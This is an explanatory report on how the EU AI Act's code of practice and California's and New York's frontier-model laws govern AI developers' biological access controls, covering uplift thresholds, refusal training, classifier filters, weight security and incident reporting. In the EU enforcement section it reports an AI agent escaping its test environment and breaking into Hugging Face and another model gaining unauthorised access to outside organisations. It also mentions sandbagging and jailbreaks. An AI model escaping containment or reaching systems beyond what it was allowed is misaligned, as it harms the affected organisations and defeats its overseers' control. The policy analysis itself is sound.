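# Government mandates for frontier AI developers' biological access controls

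## Biological access controls and their voluntary origin

Biological access controls are measures that the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model uses to limit the dangerous biological help people can get from it. They include tests of what the model can do, training that makes it refuse some requests, filters on questions and answers, checks on accounts, and security around the model itself. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run these controls. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A model that helps a laboratory design a vaccine may also be able to help someone make a biological weapon, so developers use the controls to try to block weapons work while still allowing vaccine work.

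Developers built biological access controls before any law required them. Since 2025, the European Union, California and New York have written parts of the practice into law, while the US federal government has mostly relied on requests and voluntary agreements. Judging whether the mandates strengthen the controls or only codify existing practice requires knowing what the controls consist of and how much developers had done voluntarily.

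### Uplift, and what still stands in the way

Developers measure the danger by uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other sources open to them. Anthropic asks outside experts to score its models on a five-step scale. The scale appears in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. A score of 0 means the model offers nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. A score of 2 means it gives specific information that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, and a 4 means it offers rare insight that only a few people in the world could provide. The biology experts gave the model a median score of 2.

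How much a person gains from a model depends on what they already know. A novice doesn't know which steps matter, what order they go in, or what to do when one fails. A trained biologist knows most of that already, so a model mainly saves them time and helps in neighbouring specialities. Developers therefore worry about two events. The first is a novice making a weapon that already exists, which is dangerous because there are vastly more novices than experts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that years of required training have kept the pool of possible attackers small, and that models are lowering this barrier. The second is an expert making a new weapon, which far fewer people could attempt but against which defenders would have no defence ready.

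Novices may not gain the most in practice. Anthropic's testers found that the model gave optimistic plans and understated practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of its figures were guesses, and some quantities were wrong by an order of magnitude. People who knew how to question the model caught such errors more often, while others carried them forward. So the people who need the most help are also the least able to notice when it is bad. This offers some unintended protection for now, but that protection will shrink as models become more accurate.

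Physical barriers also remain. A model can find and exploit a software flaw without leaving the computer, but in biology, as SecureBio points out, somebody has to obtain materials, get access to equipment and carry out the laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model the company released in September, treats practical laboratory skill as one of the main bottlenecks for novices. It emphasizes the ability to work out why an experiment failed and tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. Many suppliers of made-to-order DNA add another barrier by screening orders for dangerous sequences and checking who is buying. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest American developers, calls this screening a critical chokepoint in its survey of safeguards, but adds that no law compelled suppliers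 to do it and that some did not.

Because of these barriers, sceptics can fairly argue that a high score on a test of biological knowledge does not show that anyone could succeed in a real laboratory. Developers can also use the barriers to decide what their controls should target. OpenAI expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it is less concerned about a single answer getting past one safeguard. Its controls are meant to make that long conversation slow, visible and unreliable. OpenAI says it wants to create "friction", which is a more modest aim than making misuse impossible.

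### The controls in the order a request meets them

How a model responds to a request for help with a dangerous pathogen depends largely on what its developer learned from testing it before release. Testers give the model laboratory problems and biological benchmarks (fixed sets of questions), ask experts to probe it, and sometimes run uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who do not. Because a refusal can hide an ability, developers often test a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual safety training. On some tests, OpenAI instead counts every refusal as a correct answer, which produces a deliberately high estimate. The company still regards its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model could do, since better prompting or further training might draw out more.

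The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it has said stronger safeguards must apply. Developers could in principle limit risk itself, by estimating how likely a biological attack is and how many people it would harm, but ability is easier to test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the risk-based approach as more direct but hard to carry out reliably, because the estimates are so uncertain. By May 2025, according to the Forum, developers were converging on a threshold of "non-expert uplift", which a model crosses when it gives people without training specialised knowledge and troubleshooting help they would otherwise lack.

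Developers must judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has reached its novice threshold, and treats its recent models as if they had. GPT-6 Astra scored above OpenAI's cutoffs on three of the four tests for novice uplift. OpenAI thinks two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative, but it applies the safeguards as a precaution. Both companies therefore apply safeguards when they cannot rule out danger. This caution is sensible given the stakes, but the decision still rests with the company that wants to sell the model.

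Once a model is over the threshold, the developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests by showing it many examples and rewarding it for declining or giving a safe answer. On OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses to the most severe biological requests, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for answering harmless biology questions fell from 0.989 to 0.978, so the gain in safety came with a small loss of usefulness. A more basic limitation, according to the Frontier Model Forum, is that refusal training changes how the model behaves but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Some developers also remove hazardous material from the training data, but much of the same knowledge is useful for vaccine research, and a model can sometimes reconstruct a missing piece from harmless ones.

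Because refusals can fail, developers also filter users' requests and the model's answers with separate programs, usually smaller AI models called classifiers. OpenAI runs a fast classifier over every conversation to flag sensitive subjects, then passes the flagged conversations to a slower model that blocks the answer if it falls into a forbidden category. OpenAI trains these filters separately from the model's own refusals so that the two are less likely to share a weakness.

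Most of Anthropic's applications instead pass flagged biology questions to an older model, Claude Opus 5, according to the product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's strongest generally available model as of late 2026. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as past the novice threshold too, so rerouted users get less help, but from a model still capable enough for safeguards to apply.

Filters are imprecise in biology because dangerous work and ordinary research look so much alike. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, an August 2026 notice from Anthropic, explains that the company chose to launch Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked rather than delay the model for everyone else. Anthropic later narrowed the filters to reduce false alarms. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer verified access, which gives vetted researchers some of the help that the companies refuse to the public.

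Filters check individual conversations, while account monitoring tracks what a person does over time. OpenAI sends an account that triggers enough warnings to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. It can then tighten the filters for that account, cut off its access to advanced biology, or suspend or ban it. Business customers who build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI act against one person instead of the whole business. Such monitoring requires records, and Anthropic by default keeps 30 days of data from its Fable models for safety monitoring, although some customers can still use Fable 5.2 without that retention.

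These controls fail if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A person with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and account checks, and can remove its refusals. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone may download, give up these controls by choice. The current edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) grades the company's protection of weights on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. For models with dangerous biological ability, it recommends the second level, plus further measures against insiders and well-funded criminal or terrorist groups. Google DeepMind reasons that the people who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft.

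That argument is persuasive for lone attackers and small groups, but less so for governments. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warns that a frontier model's raw abilities could speed up such programmes. States are also better able than other actors to steal a frontier model.

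### Voluntary commitments, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have internal and external testers check their models for biological and other risks before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations.

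Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a document, called a frontier framework, setting out the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable and what it would do to stay below them. Fortune (2025) reports that Google also renewed its promise to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments.

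The leading companies already had frameworks when they promised in Seoul to write them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, a few days before the summit, and that first version set thresholds for four subjects, including biosecurity. The Seoul commitments thus asked a larger group of companies to do what a few already did. They raised the same question that the laws now raise, which is whether they add to existing practice or only describe it.

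For about a year and a half, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the biological thresholds were promises about future models. The company grades its safeguards by AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are loosely modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. ASL-3 adds stronger filters against weapons-related requests and tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) records that, after biological tests, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the level of uplift that calls for ASL-3, so it released the model under those safeguards.

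OpenAI moved in the same direction within weeks. In June its executives said they expected upcoming models to reach the "High" level of biological risk in its Preparedness Framework, at which a model could help people with little or no scientific background (Fortune, 2025). In July the company treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as its first model at that level. In 2026 it extended the classification to GPT-5.5 Instant, the first of its fast "Instant" models for everyday use to receive it.

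Anthropic and OpenAI took these steps before any European or American duties for frontier models applied to them, although both could anticipate the European ones. This is the best evidence that voluntary practice had substance, because the companies blocked customers and used extra computing to follow rules they had written for themselves.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 is evidence against relying on voluntary action. The model came out without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limits. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the card was coming, but a week later it had still not appeared. Google later published one and maintained throughout that it had tested the model before release, so the lapse was in disclosure. But outsiders could not confirm the testing in the meantime, and Google faced no penalty for the delay.

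Other companies did much less. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), a comparison by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, credited Anthropic with more than ten reported biological and chemical evaluations of Claude Opus 4. It found none for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

### What the developers state in late 2026

The three leading developers now describe their biological thresholds as follows.

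| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with a basic technical background in making and using a known weapon | CB-2: the model can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a team would need to develop a novel weapon |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for a novice in creating a known severe threat | Critical: help for an expert in developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or completion of the whole engineering cycle without a person |
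| Google DeepMind | Tracked level: uplift for people with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Critical level: uplift for people with low to medium resources, with additional expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic and OpenAI use nearly the same pair of thresholds under different names, and both place their September 2026 models between the two. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 is below the higher threshold because its original ideas are weak, its strategic judgement is poor and it makes expert-level mistakes. The company has still restricted the model's help with the most sensitive research biology, although its own threshold did not require this. It considers the remaining risk of catastrophe from known weapons low but not negligible. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell short on all four tests for the Critical level. OpenAI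 is already preparing for a model that passes them, and has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists on what the threats and safeguards would then be.

Google DeepMind defines its biological levels by the size of the harm, and neither level deals separately with an expert who designs something new. In its framework, the company is also the most candid about competition. It measures uplift against a world without generative AI, which is a strict baseline, but it also considers what other companies already offer when deciding whether it may release a model. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that its own release adds little risk, and it may accept weaker security for the weights on similar grounds.

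The reasoning is sound for one company deciding alone, but if every developer followed it, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Google DeepMind acknowledges this problem, writing that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. More developers have adopted safeguards, at least on paper. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the company's own framework.

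### Four questions for a mandate

The leading developers already test for biological danger, publish frameworks and filter requests. A law requiring these practices would raise the standard for them only if it also specified how thorough the tests must be or how well the safeguards must work.

A government mandate that changes nothing at Anthropic could still have a large effect if it covers companies that report no biological tests. It would also weaken the argument that a careful company may relax its precautions because a careless one has taken none.

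Companies wrote their own frameworks and can rewrite them. A law might make it harder to weaken biological access controls by setting a minimum, holding a company to its own published text, or only requiring it to announce a change. These options differ greatly in how well they would protect a safeguard that has become expensive.

Most of what the public knows about these controls comes from the companies that run them. OpenAI publishes a summary of its safeguards report but keeps the full version internal, reasonably explaining that some details would help attackers. Outside testers get access to some models, but SecureBio, which does such testing, observes that companies often set the scope of the tests.

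A mandate that does none of these things only makes a voluntary practice a legal duty, without changing the standard the companies had set.

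## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, was the first of these mandates to bind frontier developers. It requires them, in a few general sentences, to find and reduce large-scale risks from their models. A voluntary code of practice supplies the detail, including nearly everything about biological weapons. Developers can reject the code but must still obey the Act, so the EU's requirements for biological safeguards depend on how the code relates to the Act.

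### The duties in the Act

The Act reserves its strictest rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. According to the law firm Steptoe, a model falls into this class under Article 51 if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can also designate a model trained with less computation, on its own initiative or after a scientific panel raises an alert.

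The 10^25 threshold depends only on computing, so a developer can work out in advance whether a planned model will cross it, which makes the rule easy to apply. But a model can cross it without being good at virology, and a small specialised model can be dangerous while staying below it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text of Article 2, which covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that company is based. American and Chinese developers therefore have the same duties as European ones if they offer their models there.

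Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate its model by state-of-the-art methods, including attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. According to the Future of Life Institute's annotated *Article 55*, these duties came into force on 2 August 2025.

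None of the four mentions biology. The subject appears in recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals create no duties of their own. A developer could not learn from the Act alone which biological tests to run, how reliable a filter has to be, or how much risk is too much.

### Who signed the code

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including the developers it would govern, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, divides that chapter into ten commitments and puts much of the detail in appendices.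 The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have since confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance.

By the chapter's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the Act. A company that does not sign can follow a European harmonised standard, which carries a presumption of conformity to the extent that it covers the duties. Otherwise, under *Article 55*, it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A non-signatory has the same duties to test, mitigate, report and secure as a signatory, but it gives up a method of proof that the Commission has already accepted.

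The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model in the systemic-risk class, so the safety chapter does not yet apply to them. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the part relevant to biological weapons, and must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

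The three developers with the best-known biological controls have all signed the code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not, and it remains absent from the list of signatories. DeepSeek has not signed either. The Future of Life Institute found no reported biological evaluations for its R1 model, so signing would have required the company to change a great deal. The Act still binds DeepSeek for any systemic-risk model it places on the EU market, but without the code there is no agreed text for assessing its biological testing.

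### From a list of risks to a release decision

Suppose a signatory has trained a model far above the computing threshold, and early tests suggest it could guide a novice through work on a dangerous virus. The company must notify the Commission. It must also internally approve its frontier framework, which the chapter calls a Safety and Security Framework, at least two weeks before release. Within five business days of that approval, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

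A company that signs cannot leave biology off its list of risks, because the chapter specifies four that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors and models that significantly increase the harm such actors could do. These match developers' existing concerns about novices and experts. The entry also covers accidents, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds concern someone creating a weapon or a comparable threat.

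The company next writes scenarios describing how the harm might come about. The chapter requires only that their number and level of detail be "appropriate", which leaves the company wide discretion. Its choice of scenarios affects how rigorous later testing must be, because testers have to match the skill of the attackers in the scenario at drawing out a model's abilities. Ordinary prompting may be enough if the attacker is a lone novice typing questions, but testers have to retrain the model if the scenario involves a trained team that can retrain a stolen copy.

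The chapter requires evaluations to be at least "state of the art", a demanding and unusual standard. The glossary places this beyond "best practice", meaning the methods that developers already accept as the best. A company therefore cannot defend a weak biological test by pointing out that its rivals use the same one. It would also be hard to call a test state of the art once it had become too easy, as OpenAI suspects two of its own have. When one developer or an academic group devises a better test, the standard rises and other developers should in principle catch up.

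Under the chapter, testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They need relevant expertise, which they can show with a doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years' work in the field. They also need enough time, which the chapter suggests is 20 business days for most risks and methods. The company must look for ways the model might deliberately underperform, and must test its safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaks (prompts that make a model act against its training). Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. But the chapter does not specify a biological benchmark, pathogen or pass mark. It mentions uplift studies only as one example of a suitable method, and the company decides which tests to run and how to interpret the scores.

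The company must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The Frontier Model Forum had warned that this is hard to do reliably, but under the chapter the estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate", so a company can meet the requirement without addressing the uncertainty.

The chapter's closest equivalent to a capability threshold is a "systemic risk tier". Signatories must define such tiers for CBRN risk, although they may use other criteria for risks outside the specified four. The tiers must be measurable, be based on the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. These conditions do not set how dangerous a model may become before it reaches a tier, so two signatories could set their biological tiers at very different levels of danger and both follow the code. Each would have to explain its choice to the AI Office.

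Anthropic and OpenAI appear to meet the formal conditions already, since each has a higher threshold that its current models have not reached. The rule would start to matter when a model reached the highest tier, because the developer would then have to write a new one above it. This keeps a framework from running out of tiers, but it also means that no tier in the code automatically ends development.

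Signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The company describes and justifies how it will use the tiers to decide whether risk is acceptable, and applies a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or people get around its safeguards. The chapter does not specify the size of the margin. If the company finds the risk acceptable, it may release the model. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The company makes this decision alone and does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

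Google DeepMind's framework allows it to justify a release by pointing to a rival's less guarded model. The chapter limits this kind of argument in one case. A signatory may skip outside evaluation, among other things, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model, but only if it knows the reference model's inner details, including its parameters, which rules out a competitor's closed model. The chapter sets no such limit on the release decision itself, so a company could try the argument there. It would have to make the case in writing to a regulator, which might well discourage a weak argument.

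### Forecasting the next tier

For each risk with tiers, a framework under the code must also estimate when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must state its assumptions. For biology, Anthropic and OpenAI would in effect be estimating when they will have a model that could help specialists develop a new biological threat. Such estimates would give governments and vaccine makers some time to prepare, which they don't get if a company first announces on release day that a model has crossed a threshold.

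In the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, signatories have begun to work out how to produce these forecasts. At its third meeting, in March 2026, members considered combining companies' estimates into one industry-wide view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The chapter permits signatories to use such combined forecasts. One advantage is that a company could contribute a date without publicly revealing its plans for a particular model.

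The companies would first need to be forecasting the same event. Anthropic defines its higher biological threshold by what a model can do and Google DeepMind by the scale of harm, so an average of their two dates would have no clear meaning. A useful forecast would require a common definition of at least one tier. If the Taskforce agreed on one, it would bring the code closer to a shared biological standard than anything in its present text. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* records that the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, returned to model safety and managing systemic risk.

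### Safeguards and the security of the weights

A company that concludes its model is too dangerous to release unprotected must add safeguards. The chapter's examples include most of those that developers already use against biological misuse: refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, the removal of harmful training data, and access that opens in stages or only to vetted users. The company may choose others, but the commitment requires its safeguards to be appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure".

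The chapter contains few of the details that matter in biology. A signatory does not have to keep users' conversations for a set period, block a particular class of questions, or verify that a customer works in a laboratory. The chapter also does not state how often a filter may fail. It does touch on filters that stop legitimate science, in a recital that encourages developers to reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities" and accepts that such precision takes more work. Because the recital only encourages this, Anthropic's decision to launch Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked would not breach it.

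The standard for safeguards is also looser than the standard for tests. An evaluation must be at least state of the art, but a safeguard need only be appropriate, which under the glossary can mean following best practice, the state of the art or something newer. The difference is sensible because nobody yet knows which combination of filters and refusals works best, and a law that fixed one in 2025 could have stopped developers from replacing it with a better one. But an official who thinks a biological filter is too weak has no figure to cite and must argue that the filter does not keep the risk acceptable by the company's own criteria.

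The chapter is more specific about theft. A signatory must at least protect its weights from insiders and from a non-state group of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with major hacking infrastructure but no prior access to the company. The appendix lists measures that include a register of every device that stores the parameters, at least 256-bit encryption, background checks on staff who can reach the weights, and access reviews at least every six months. A company may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the substitution to the AI Office.

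These attackers closely resemble the insiders and well-funded criminal groups that Google DeepMind already plans for in its framework. Neither text requires a defence against a hostile government. The code calls for signatories to consider "other expected threat actors", and a developer concerned about state weapons programmes might include them, but the decision rests with the developer. The code's minimum standard is therefore about as high as the one Google DeepMind had already set for itself in biology. The code's list of measures adds concrete steps that an inspector could check, which companies' public frameworks seldom contain.

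None of the security commitment applies to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. A thief would have little reason to steal it, since a better one is free to download. Our hypothetical model would probably not qualify for this exemption, but each strong open release raises the capability level below which the code requires no protection for a closed model.

### The Model Report

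The company must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the day the model goes on the market. In it, the company explains in detail why the risk is acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. The report includes the results of every relevant evaluation, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each, so that officials can judge the answers themselves. The company must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities, and describe the limitations of its safeguards. It may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it.

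The Model Report is probably the code's largest addition to voluntary practice on biological controls. It gives a government body the kind of detail that OpenAI leaves out of its public summary. Officials could use it to compare two companies' biological filters, or to notice that a company had judged a high test score harmless for a poor reason.

The code gives the public less information than it gives the AI Office. A signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and the chapter sets no deadline for doing so. If the code had applied to Google's late disclosure on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company would have had to give the AI Office a report at once, but the public might still have waited just as long. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business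 days to report, provided it delivers an interim report with its reasons for proceeding.

The duty to report continues after release. If a company makes a deliberate change that materially undermines its original justification for release, it must reassess the risk and finish an updated report before the changed model reaches users. A company could still open its filters to more biology questions, but if its justification had depended on those filters, it would first have to show the AI Office why the risk remained acceptable without them. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a stronger one is about to replace it.

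A developer that changes its framework must log how and why, and the new version must still be at least state of the art. The developer must also review the framework every 12 months, including any failures to follow it. It may therefore change its biological thresholds, and may even raise them, but the code requires it to give its reasons to an authority that can fine it.

### Reports of serious incidents

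After release, the company must watch how people use the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm.

| Harm in which the model was involved | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
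| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period begins when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in the incident. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events and, eventually, the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguard that failed.

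This timetable suits a cyberattack better than an outbreak. A disease can spread for days or weeks before anyone recognises it as deliberate, and investigators may take even longer to connect it with a chatbot. Once the company learns of the connection, it has up to ten days to report a death, although the information may be most useful to health authorities during those days. The code does require the company to act "without undue delay".

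A more serious gap is that the chapter sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses. If a user gets past the filters, obtains accurate instructions for growing a pathogen, and then gives up, the chapter would class this as a near miss. The company may have to update its Model Report, and its report on any later incident should include patterns of near misses. But people have seldom used biological weapons, so near misses are likely to be almost all the evidence about whether the controls work. The AI Office would learn far more if companies had to promptly report each serious failure of a biological filter than if they had to report only after casualties.

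### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year after they took effect. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes this as a grace period in which developers could work with the AI Office. The period ended on 2 August 2026. An amending law that had entered into force days earlier postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk AI systems, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but enforcement against developers of general-purpose models went ahead.

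The Commission can escalate its enforcement in steps. It can demand information and, if a company does not answer, send a second demand that carries a fine. It can also evaluate a model itself, require access for that purpose, and order a company to take specific measures. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

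The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, which is more than an extra biological evaluation would cost. Losing the European market would probably be a greater threat to such a company.

The AI Office used its powers for the first time on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model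 (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release.

Virkkunen's account does not mention biological weapons, but the subjects it covers still matter to biological access controls, because a company that lost its model weights or failed to monitor its users would also lose control over dangerous biological help. The immediate cause of the Commission's interest was cybersecurity. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

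By October the Commission was investigating both companies over these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first enforcement test of the rules. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. The investigation is a small example of what a mandate adds, since under the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 a government that found a company's answers insufficient could only ask again.

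In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response, and whether new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The accounts published by early December describe requests for information but no fine, recall or binding order. The Commission has therefore used only its mildest enforcement step, and only in a case about hacking. How it would judge a biological threshold or a weak biological filter remains unknown.

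It is also doubtful whether it could judge one well. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They must cover cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation as well as CBRN risk, for every developer in the class. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may notice a neglected biological test long before an official does. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding obligations still rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results. The criticism has force on biology,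 because an official who cannot rerun a test must largely trust the company's interpretation of it.

The amending law of July 2026 also gave the Commission exclusive competence to supervise AI systems whose maker developed the underlying model (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). That would include a developer's own chatbot, where many biological filters and account checks operate. The change may make those controls easier to inspect, although the duties in Article 55 still concern the model and the developer's handling of its risks.

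A legal dispute arising from the hacking cases could matter more for biology than the staffing or the new role. The two companies' models were being tested when they broke into other organisations, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's reach. But Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and the code's signatories accept that they should manage risk throughout a model's life. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not bind a company that kept a model with dangerous biological ability in its own laboratories. The code's protections for unreleased weights would then be entirely voluntary in the months before release, when a thief could take a model before the company has finished building its safeguards.

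## The California and New York frontier-model laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including biological weapons. It expressly covers models that a developer uses only internally, while lawyers still dispute whether the European rules do. On most other points, it requires less than the European code. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, but replaced most of its text with California's in early 2026. Developers must comply with the New York version from 1 January 2027.

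Both legislatures knew that they were writing existing practice into law. In the statute's opening findings, California's legislature said that the major developers had already made frontier frameworks a voluntary best practice, but that some developers did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public (AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's findings repeat the passage almost word for word. Brookings, an American research institute, describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that others can monitor and enforce.

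### Who must comply

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

The duties that matter most for biology fall only on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue test spares start-ups, but it also means that a well-funded company with few customers could train a model above the computing threshold without having to publish a threshold for biological risk. The company would still have to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But SB 53's civil penalties apply only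 to large frontier developers, so the company would face no fine under that law for ignoring these duties.

California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks later. It required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

The New York law does not cover companies that only host, license or build on someone else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. California's matching definition also excludes them. Neither law therefore covers a reseller that gives hidden customers access to a frontier model.

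### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

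The statute does not define expert-level assistance. The phrase describes the quality of the help, not its recipient, so advice as good as a trained virologist's could qualify even if it went to a novice. On that reading, the novice thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI already use fall within the definition. A developer could argue that a model which makes expert-level mistakes, as Anthropic's testers found with Mythos 5.1, does not yet assist at an expert's level. The developer makes this judgement first, because it writes the framework and chooses the tests.

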